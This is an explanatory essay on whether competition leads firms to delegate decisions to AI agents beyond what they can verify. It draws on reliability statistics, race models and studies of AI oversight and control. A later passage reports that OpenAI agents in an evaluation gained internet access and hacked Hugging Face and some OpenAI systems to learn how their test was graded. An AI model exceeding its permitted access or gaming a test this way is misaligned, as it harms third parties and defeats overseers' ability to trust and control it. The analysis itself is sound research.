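# Does Competition Push Firms to Delegate to Machines Beyond What They Can Verify?

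## What it means to delegate more than one can check

Firms delegate to machines when they let software take decisions or actions that a person would otherwise take or approve. Brokers' programs send orders to exchanges without a trader checking each one, and lenders' programs reject applicants. More recently, companies have started using AI agents, which are AI systems with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Many people assume that firms give machines more autonomy only as fast as they can check what the machines do, because unchecked errors cost money. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

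If the assumption is right, competition is mostly harmless, since a firm that delegated more than it could check would pay for its errors and pull back. The assumption could be wrong because rivals might push one another to delegate work that none of them can check, or because firms might delegate too much even without competitors. It also matters who pays for the errors. Some of the harm may fall on people other than the firm that delegated, and that part is the external loss.

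### Delegation, autonomy and verification

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task, and adds that people who give an agent vague instructions also hand over discretion about how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes responsibility and accountability in the transfer too. That seems to overstate what a firm transfers, since a bank whose software refuses a loan still has to explain the refusal.

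Autonomy is how much a machine may do before a person must approve, correct or stop it. It is separate from ability, a distinction that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also draws. A very capable system may have almost no autonomy, and a poor one may have a lot. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) distinguishes four levels: assisting, recommending, acting with approval and acting autonomously. The same credit model can be used at any of these levels. If it summarises an applicant's file, a human still makes the loan decision. If it may refuse the applicant itself, the bank needs far more evidence about how it works.

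Verification means finding out whether a machine's decisions are correct and safe. A firm can test the machine before release, and a person or another program can watch it during operation and step in. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) breaks this kind of control into sensing, deciding and intervening, and includes lagging indicators and too little time to react among the ways it can fail. For example, someone watching a program that trades in milliseconds may understand what is going wrong but still be too late to stop it.

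After a machine has acted, the firm can still learn from audits, complaints and losses. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), which concerns software built by AI agents, argues that successful deployment does not prove a program correct but can reveal counterexamples that earlier checks wrongly accepted. A late discovery helps less when the action is hard to undo, as with a trade, than when the firm can discard the result, as with a draft email. Late checking can also become impossible. Han describes banks whose AI supplier updates the model on its own schedule, so that six months later a bank that has changed nothing itself can no longer rerun a decision an examiner asks about.

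Verification capacity is how much machine output a firm can check well enough to catch the errors that matter, with the people, tools and time it has. A related idea in management is the span of control, the number of workers one person can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to AI by asking how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The verification gap is the part of the delegated work that exceeds verification capacity.

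Suppose an online shop uses a program to decide refund requests. A thousand arrive each day, and the shop's one reviewer can properly check 200 of them. If the program decides all thousand, the shop delegates 800 more decisions a day than it can check. It could avoid this gap by letting the program decide only the 200 that the reviewer checks and leaving the rest to staff.

The shop might try to close the gap by requiring the reviewer to approve every decision before the program acts. But in an eight-hour day the reviewer now has less than thirty seconds per request, down from about two and a half minutes, and will probably end up clicking "approve" without checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of systems that make the user an approver. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes the same problem using the economists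 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A manager can keep the sign-off while the system that proposes the options in effect decides. A firm's chart of who approves what is therefore weak evidence of how much it has delegated.

Other writers use similar terms for related ideas. Han's "Verifiability Gap" is how far the verification still available when an auditor arrives falls short of what a decision requires. This is narrower because it leaves out testing and live monitoring. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an economy-wide gap between what agents can execute and what people can afford to verify.

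### Why the gap is hard to see

Checking a random 200 of the day's 1,000 refunds reveals a lot about the 800 left unread, provided errors are common. If the program gets one request in ten wrong, the reviewer will find about twenty mistakes on the first day. For errors like these, the shop can in effect check far more than 200 refunds a day. But the sample can easily miss failures that are rare and serious, such as a reply that sends one customer's bank details to another. The reviewer can read for weeks without finding one, and still can't tell whether the program makes that mistake rarely or never.

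If a program handles n independent requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To see why, let p be the chance that the program fails on any one request. The chance that all n requests go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

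In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend it for n above 30. They also point out that the absence of a complication from a series does not mean it will never happen.

If the shop's reviewer checks 200 requests in a day and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or fifteen failures among the thousand requests the shop handles each day. The reviewer would need about 30,000 checks without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would take 150 days at 200 checks a day. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take 3 million checks without a failure, or 15,000 days of review. That is sixty years for one person working 250 days a year.

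These figures assume no failures. If one trial fails, the shop needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support the same claim of 1 in 10,000. A program can also pass the test and still have the fault. One that fails once in 100,000 requests would get through 30,000 without a failure about three times in four.

Even for refunds, a firm may need a failure rate as low as 1 in a million if it handles a million cases a day, or if one failure could ruin it. Aircraft engineers faced the problem of testing for such low rates early. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated the expected time for a test to produce one failure if a system failed once in a billion ten-hour missions. It was more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

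Running the tests faster than real life has limited benefit because, as Butler and Finelli note, somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The shop's program could probably work through 3 million old requests overnight, but checking its answers would still take 15,000 reviewer-days.

These calculations are optimistic because they hold only if the program stays the same, its errors are independent, and the reviewer never misses an error.

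When a supplier updates the model or the shop fixes a bug, the count strictly speaking starts again. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) observe in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that if the failure rate can move arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials provide no information about future ones. Even small changes can matter. In Han's experiment on credit data, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which carried it across the lender's threshold. Customers change too, so requests from December may include few of the cases that arrive in July.

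Errors also cluster. A program tends to treat similar cases alike, so a thousand requests about the same late delivery are closer to one trial than to a thousand. If the program gets that kind of case wrong, it gets the whole batch wrong. Adding a second program to check the first does not necessarily help, because both may fail on the same cases. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot assume separately written programs fail independently, and Catalini and colleagues raise the same concern about using AI to verify AI.

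If a tired reviewer notices only half of the failures, a clean record provides half as much evidence, and the 150 days become 300. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guidance paper for medical researchers, tells them to ask of any report of zero harms how thorough the detection was, how many patients the study followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a firm that reports no incidents.

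The 3/n rule also concerns only one known kind of failure. Li and colleagues study a harder case, the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. In 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, an AI judge and a clustering program found 538 kinds of failure, though the number depends on how finely one sorts them. In repeated draws from this set, their method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of meeting a new kind of failure was below one in ten, which is a very modest assurance. When a cheap automatic labeller did most of the checking, with audits to correct for its mistakes, the number of trusted labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

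A shop that restarts its count after every failure, without repairing anything, will eventually get its 30,000 clean requests, whatever the true failure rate. The bound that Li and colleagues compute avoids this problem because it stays valid however often the tester looks at it. But it doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, and they concede that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

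### Three questions for every case

Since a clean record says so little about rare failures, the absence of accidents cannot settle whether firms stay within what they can check. It is more useful to look at particular decisions to delegate and put the same questions to each, whether the case is high-frequency trading, the loss at the broker Knight Capital, automated lending, autopilots in cars or the AI agents of 2025 and 2026:

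1. Did the machine's authority exceed what the firm could check?
2. Was the missing check impossible, costly, or cheap and simply omitted?
3. Would the firm have acted differently without rivals?

Whether a firm delegated more than it could check depends on what the machine was able to do, which may be far more than it usually did. For example, a refund program that normally pays out twenty dollars but has access to the whole bank account has authority over the whole account.

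How far competition explains a missing check depends on the kind of check. A check that takes 15,000 reviewer-days delays a launch or raises a price, so a rival who skips it gains an advantage, and competition is a plausible reason for skipping it. If nobody knows how to perform a check, a firm can stay within what it can verify only by delegating less, which hurts it if customers prefer a rival that did not hold back. But a firm that skips a check that would have taken an afternoon saves almost nothing. Pressure from rivals may still have contributed by making everyone hurry, but carelessness explains the omission just as well.

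Whether the firm would have acted differently without rivals is the hardest of the three questions to answer. Logs, contracts and budgets can often settle the other two because those concern what happened, whereas this one is hypothetical. Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, revenue or position that a firm expects if it delegates later or less than its rivals, and such expectations leave little evidence. Competition can also push firms to be more careful, because customers who want to leave a careless firm need a more careful one to go to. Comparing a handful of competitors does not settle the question either. Narayanan and Kapoor look at four self-driving companies, find that market success went with safety, and judge the link to be causal. They may be right, but the four companies also differ in money, technology and management, and all of them had rivals, so the comparison does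 not show what a firm without rivals would have done.

Documents from the time are one kind of evidence about whether competition led a firm to check less. An email that proposes cutting a test because a competitor launches in March is stronger evidence than testimony after a loss, when "everyone was doing it" is a convenient defence. But the email shows only that somebody gave the competitor as a reason, perhaps for something they wanted to do anyway. A record that the firm had dropped the test before any competitor appeared would be fairly strong evidence that competition was not the cause.

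If public agencies and monopolies, which have no rivals, also delegate more to machines than they can check, then competition is not necessary for such delegation, though competition could still make the problem worse. The comparison is imperfect because an agency may also differ from a firm in other ways, such as being unable to go bankrupt.

The best evidence would probably come from changes in competition around the same firm, such as when a rival enters or leaves the market, or when a regulator makes a check compulsory for every firm, so that skipping it no longer gives any of them a lawful advantage. If the firm checks less after a rival enters, with the same managers and the same product, competition becomes a much better explanation. But rivals often enter because a new technology has arrived, and that technology would have given the firm a reason to delegate more even without a new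 rival. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a second firm that got the technology but not the rival.

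## The view that verification limits delegation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep control of their machines mainly because losing it would hurt business. "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense," they write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They acknowledge that a firm saves the effort of specifying and supervising each part of a large task if it lets an AI system do the whole thing. But the firm then understands less of what the system is doing and has fewer chances to step in, and they think this risk will stop most firms from ceding too much control. They predict that specifying, monitoring and correcting machines will make up a growing share of human work, and that market forces will drive most of this change.

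Narayanan and Kapoor base this view partly on how slowly organisations have adopted complex models for important decisions. In earlier work they listed about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques that are easier to understand, and they think safety is a major reason. Their example of the danger is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody knows in advance. The example is good evidence that complex models are hard to verify, but weaker evidence that organisations wait until they have verified them, because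 the tool reached hospitals anyway.

### Control without approving every action

The argument would be implausible if verification required a person to approve everything an AI system does. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that as one extreme and leaving safety decisions to the AI itself as the other. They argue that having a person review every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe product outcompetes the reviewed one. They concede, then, that competition can drive out at least one kind of checking. The view therefore depends on controls that take less work catching enough of the errors.

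The online shop with the refund program could use many safeguards. It could audit a sample of decisions every month and set an alarm for days when payouts are unusually high. A circuit breaker could stop all payments once they pass a fixed total. Under the security principle of least privilege, the program would have access only to a small refund account. A fail-safe would send requests back to staff if the program malfunctioned, and a one-day delay on payments would let staff cancel mistakes. Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents need more than a human in the loop, and they discuss auditing, live monitoring and steering.

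Some of these controls help even when the firm can't tell how often the program fails. A $5,000 daily limit on refunds caps the money the shop can lose in a day, whether serious errors happen once in a thousand requests or once in a million. But this works only for harms the firm can cap, and a spending limit wouldn't stop the program from sending one customer's bank details to another.

### Why a firm would hold back

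The more an error costs a firm, the longer a careful manager will wait before delegating. Suppose the shop saves $2 of staff time on each request the program decides, and a serious error costs it $20,000. Leaving other errors aside, delegation saves money only if serious errors occur less than once in 10,000 requests. By the 3/n rule, the shop needs about 30,000 properly checked requests without a serious error to be reasonably confident of that. More generally, a firm that saves s per decision and loses L per error breaks even at an error rate of s/L, and needs about 3L/s checked decisions without an error to show that the true rate is lower.

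L includes only the firm's own loss. If customers bear nine tenths of the $20,000, the shop loses $2,000 per error and needs only 3,000 clean requests before it delegates. At 200 checks a day, that takes fifteen days of review instead of 150. The calculation also assumes that the manager treats missing evidence as a risk. A manager who takes 200 clean requests as proof that the program is safe will hand everything over on the second day.

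Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to try a system on less important work first, and to trust it with consequential decisions only after it performs reliably there. This should catch a system that often misreads instructions, but it is less likely to catch failures that are rare or that arise only in the more important work.

A firm can also lose customers because of errors. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the company's reputation suffers immediately. Buyers who worry about errors can ask for evidence before they sign a contract. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But people often buy things they have concerns about, and a buyer who asks for evidence may get only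 an average success rate.

A manager also has to defend the decision. Han describes a Verifiability Gap in banking that widens as an agent gains authority, because more important decisions require more evidence. A bank can close the gap by keeping better records or by giving the agent less to decide. Under what Han calls "evidence-contingent delegation", the bank may delegate only as much as its evidence supports, and it must reauthorise the agent whenever the model, the way agents work together or the stored evidence changes materially.

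A manager who followed Han's rule would behave as the verification view predicts, but Han does not show that managers follow the rule. Large financial companies are already deploying agents, and Han describes a practice in which banks grant authority once, based on accuracy figures from when they first took on the supplier. Using real credit applications, Han also found that a system can reproduce its decisions perfectly after losing the ability to tell one case from another, so an auditor who only reran the decisions would miss the problem.

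A manager who wants to refuse must also have the power to do so. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that an organisation has control only if somebody can spot a serious problem, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what was decided, and would personally lose something by failing to act. They ask organisations to name that person and to show that somebody has used or tested the power to halt the system. One precedent they cite is the cord that any worker on Toyota's production lines may pull to halt the factory without being punished. Toyota has many rivals, so competition evidently doesn't rule out such a power. But Rosenbacke and colleagues think that in frontier AI, the pressures on companies, investors and countries leave nobody able to say no. If they are right, managers are least likely to refuse where competition is most intense.

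### Why better models have not settled the matter

AI models have become much more capable since Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2025. They argue that firms still hold back partly because agents remain unpredictable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one that simulates airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail. Accuracy rose sharply over the period, but Narayanan said in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

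Consistency, one of the measures Rabanser and colleagues use, affects how much a firm has to check. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that are both right 70% of the time can therefore differ in consistency. If one always succeeds at 70% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, its consistency is 1, and a firm can give it only the tasks it can do. If the other has a 70% chance of success at every task, its consistency is 0.4², or 0.16, and the firm has to check everything it produces. They found low consistency in all the models.

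Reviewers could still save time if an agent reported lower confidence when it was wrong, because they could then focus on the doubtful cases. Confidence scores generally got better at separating successes from failures on the customer-service tasks, but they did not improve noticeably on the general-assistant tasks, where they got worse for some of the newest models.

The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, Rabanser and colleagues tried a single agent design for each set of tasks, and stronger models have come out since. The larger problem for the verification view is that firms may not hold back even when unreliability gives them a reason to. In his keynote, Narayanan says that many companies that hastily automated business processes with agents are now discovering the limits, the costs and even the legal liabilities. Those companies delegated first and learned from their errors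 later. Their experience supports the view as a prediction of where firms end up, but contradicts the stronger claim that firms never delegate more than they can check.

Software development offers some evidence that checking is a bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. AI speeds up building, but delivery includes testing the code and understanding it well enough to answer for it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports a study in which coding agents increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) by 65%, while releases rose by only 20%. If firms had shipped whatever the agents wrote, one might expect releases to have risen much more. But the number of releases does not show how carefully anyone checked each one. If all the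 extra code was eventually released, the average release contained about seven times as much code as before.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more specific about where the limit lies. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify precisely. He thinks people will keep the loosely specified ones because of "unknown unknowns". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing divide between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. If verification limits delegation, firms would mostly delegate tasks whose results are easy to check.

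### How much autonomy people give agents

Agent use roughly fits that prediction. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and software is unusually easy to check because a firm can run it before releasing it. But programmers also built the first agents, so the pattern may partly reflect their early access to the technology.

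Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies use Claude in their own products. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude labelled 73% of the calls as appearing to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible.

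The company also studied whole sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

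But interruptions are a rough measure of oversight, because the logs do not show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

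Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang" from the Claude Code data, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that users had been giving the existing models less freedom than they could handle. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. But it warns that this is not directly comparable with turn length, because METR measures how long a human would need. OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make a similar case, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely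 exist anywhere else*. All three companies sell AI, so they benefit if customers delegate more.

A deployment overhang would not show that firms stay within what they can verify, because it compares delegation with ability. Suppose an agent could do a hundred tasks a day, but a firm gives it fifty and the firm's reviewers can check only twenty. Half of the agent's ability goes unused, and the firm still has a verification gap of thirty tasks a day. METR's figure assumes a 50% success rate, so the agent also fails half the time, and somebody has to find out which tasks it got wrong.

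The labels have weaknesses too. Anthropic's researchers checked them by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The researchers therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, although people may review some of the work later, outside the logs. Many of the riskiest calls seemed to be security tests. The data cover one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and agents have spread since then. Anthropic reports in a later study that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub has more than doubled since late 2025.

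People were involved less often in complex tasks than in simple ones, the opposite of what we would expect if difficulty of checking held delegation back. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. This explanation is sensible, but it means that people relaxed one form of checking to make delegation practical. Claude Code did stop to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so some of the control may have come from the agent's own questions.

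### Where its holders expect it to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the market does not always restrain firms. They call races to the bottom on safety "extremely common" in history and cite American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and clothing factories. These companies could pass the costs of poor safety on to others, as the shop does when its customers bear most of the cost of an error. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the race ends once regulation makes companies pay those costs themselves.

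The market also fails when buyers cannot judge quality. Consumers find it hard to assess a product's safety, and even researchers disagree about how much harm social media's recommendation algorithms cause. Yet TikTok put pressure on its competitors to rely more on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble social media in this respect and others to resemble transport, where people can more easily trace harm to its source.

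Some firms may also be too large for the market to discipline them in time. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. The company behind it might eventually go bankrupt, but only after the damage. Incentives can favour more delegation as well as less even outside these exceptions. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) attribute the AI field's bias towards full automation partly to economic incentives, alongside the culture of computer science.

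In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded more in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which discusses how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was graded. They write that known control methods would have prevented this and admit to having been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". Their exception for external losses covers part of the case, since Hugging Face was an outsider. But the agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, so OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful. Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves. OpenAI is not a typical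 firm, but it probably knows more about controlling agents than most of the companies that buy them.

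## The view that competition pulls delegation ahead of verification

A manager who knows that nobody has properly checked a machine may still use it if waiting would mean losing customers to a rival. People who hold this view can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that errors cost money, but they add that delay does too, and that firms weigh the two costs. Every firm in a market may then delegate more than it can verify, even if all of them would have preferred to check.

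### A game with two firms

An invented example shows how competition can pull delegation ahead of verification. Two firms share a market worth 100 a year, and each decides whether to check its machines before relying on them. Checking costs 10. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skips the checks, it takes 70 and leaves the other 30, because it reaches customers sooner or charges less. A firm that skips the checks also loses an expected 15 to errors.

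| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm checks** | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| **Firm skips** | 70 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 |

Skipping earns the firm 15 more whatever its rival does. The firm earns 55 instead of 40 if the rival checks, and 35 instead of 20 if the rival skips. So both firms skip and earn 35 each, although each would have earned 40 if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

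If the expected loss is L instead of 15, skipping earns 70 − L, compared with 40 for checking, when the rival checks, and 50 − L, compared with 20, when the rival skips. In both cases, checking is the better choice once L exceeds 30.

A firm without a rival would keep the whole market whether or not it checked. If checking still cost it 10, it would skip the checks only if L were below 10. Competition raises that threshold to 30, because a firm that skips the checks also gains 20 in sales. So if L is between 10 and 30, the firm skips the checks because of competition, and if L is below 10, it would have skipped them anyway.

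L includes only the damage the firm itself pays for. Suppose the errors cause an expected 60 of damage, of which customers and bystanders bear 45. The firm bears only 15, so it skips a check that costs 10 and would have prevented 60 of harm. If the law made the firm bear more than half of the damage, L would exceed 30 and both firms would check.

But the firms can race even if there is no external loss. If 15 is all the damage there is, the firm pays for everything and skips the check anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such races to end once companies bear the costs of poor safety themselves, and here that would not be enough. A rule that made both firms check would work, and each firm would be 5 better off under it. (Customers might not be, since the game ignores what they gain from a cheaper or earlier product.)

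Real firms also compete for more than one year. Suppose each firm checks for as long as the other does. A firm that stops first gains 15 in the first year, then loses 5 a year once its rival stops too, and by the fifth year it is worse off than if it had kept checking. Two patient firms might therefore both keep checking. This works only if each can tell whether the other still checks, which is hard to see from outside.

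### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and only one can win. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The model draws each team's capability c at random between 0 and some number µ. The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

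A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a company, e would be close to 1 if losing the race meant going out of business.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so this raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety. For two teams with e and µ both equal to 1, s is one half, and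 so is the risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With full information, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's known |
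|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same as first row, but e = ½ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as first row, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Raising µ makes the race safer because differences in skill then matter more, and a team gains less by cutting precautions. When µ is close to 0, the teams take no precautions. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, because teams mind losing less.

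More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other parameters. Knowing only their own is more dangerous in the third row of the table, but never at full enmity.

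More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With e at one half and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The teams cut safety even though a disaster would wipe out everything the winner hoped to gain. As in the two-firm game, a race can happen even when nobody else bears the loss. The model also suggests that the problem is more likely in real markets where the leader is barely ahead, because a leader far ahead of its rivals has room to be careful.

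But most firms that use machines are not in a contest with a single prize. Two online shops with refund programs can both survive, so e is probably well below 1 for them. AI laboratories, some of which cite their rivals as a reason not to slow down alone, are closer to the model. Armstrong and colleagues also assume, without testing it against data, that less safety always means more speed. But a check that finds a fault early can save a firm months of repairs.

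### Why the gap might grow

Neither game explains why the problem should get worse as AI improves. Catalini and colleagues try to, using two costs that change at different speeds. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it falls more slowly, or even rises, because verification depends on experienced people. They write the verification cost as w × t/S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time it takes to learn whether a result is good, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A compiler can report an error in a program within milliseconds, so t is tiny, but it may be years for an investment in a start-up.

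In the model, a task is worth automating if a machine can do it for less than the human wage. It is affordable to verify if checking costs less than a budget B, the most the firm will pay for safety. These two conditions divide work into four regimes. The numbers in the table are an invented example of how 100 tasks might fall:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: 35 | Runaway risk zone: 25 |
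| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: 15 | Pure tacit zone: 25 |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that machines can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the example this is 60 − 50, or 10 tasks. But 25 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify, so the measurability gap understates the danger. Catalini and colleagues recognise this, and say that the risk comes from the runaway zone. Those 25 tasks become an actual verification gap only when a firm hands them to a machine.

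Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm rationally accepts the risk of using unchecked agents if it expects to lose less from failures than it would spend on checking. B therefore depends on liability. If firms pay little for failures, they cut their verification budgets to the minimum and fill the runaway zone with unchecked agents. Each firm also checks too little because its checks benefit others, for example by producing tools and precedents that other firms can use.

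They write a lot about competitive pressure, but in their equations, firms check too little mainly because some of the losses fall on others. The shortfall disappears once firms bear all the losses. A rival's lower price or earlier launch, which drives the two-firm game, plays little part. They do model an explicit race, but it is between countries that care about being ahead of one another.

Catalini and colleagues also argue that keeping a human in the loop is "dynamically unstable", because automation shrinks the supply of people who can check. Juniors learn by doing routine work, and firms give that work to machines first. In the simplest version of the model, the long-run stock of experience equals annual practice divided by the rate at which skills fade. If automation halves that practice, the stock eventually halves, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage. They call this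 process the "missing junior loop".

Whenever the remaining experts correct a machine, they create a record that developers can use to train its successor. One expert could refuse, but a competitor would probably take the fee instead. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". The improved machine may help a firm in the short run, but it also increases the number of tasks worth automating, and therefore the amount of work that needs checking.

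Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their model's two cost curves from data, and the paths they plot are illustrations. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the first step of the missing junior loop, but a shortage of experienced reviewers would take years to appear, and employment figures don't measure how well people check the machines' work.

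The conclusion depends heavily on verification staying slow. Catalini and colleagues propose monitoring tools and simulated practice to speed it up, and they note that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, liked many of the ideas but suspected that the theory sections were there "for the performance of theory". The central claim needs few equations. If the cost of doing work falls faster than the cost of checking it, a firm that wants to check everything has to leave more and more of the savings to others.

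### How careful firms lose ground

So far, managers have chosen to skip checks because it was profitable. A market can also shift towards less checking without any manager choosing it, if careful firms grow more slowly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede substantial control to AI. Investors would add to the pressure by moving money to businesses that can expand fastest without people. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

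*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how oversight might disappear within a company. At first, people carefully check what the AI produces. After months or years without a correction, the company removes the checks to save money, and later gives the AI vaguer goals and access to bank accounts. Companies that refuse to do the same lose to those that do. Removing the checks is a mistake if the errors that matter are rare, since a year without corrections is weak evidence about them, but a company can make that mistake and still do well for a long time.

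Hendrycks bases the argument on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies these conditions mainly to AI agents, but they can also apply to firms' checking habits. Firms differ in how much they check, they tend to keep their procedures and copy successful rivals, and some grow faster than others. It is harder to show that the firms that check less are the ones that grow faster.

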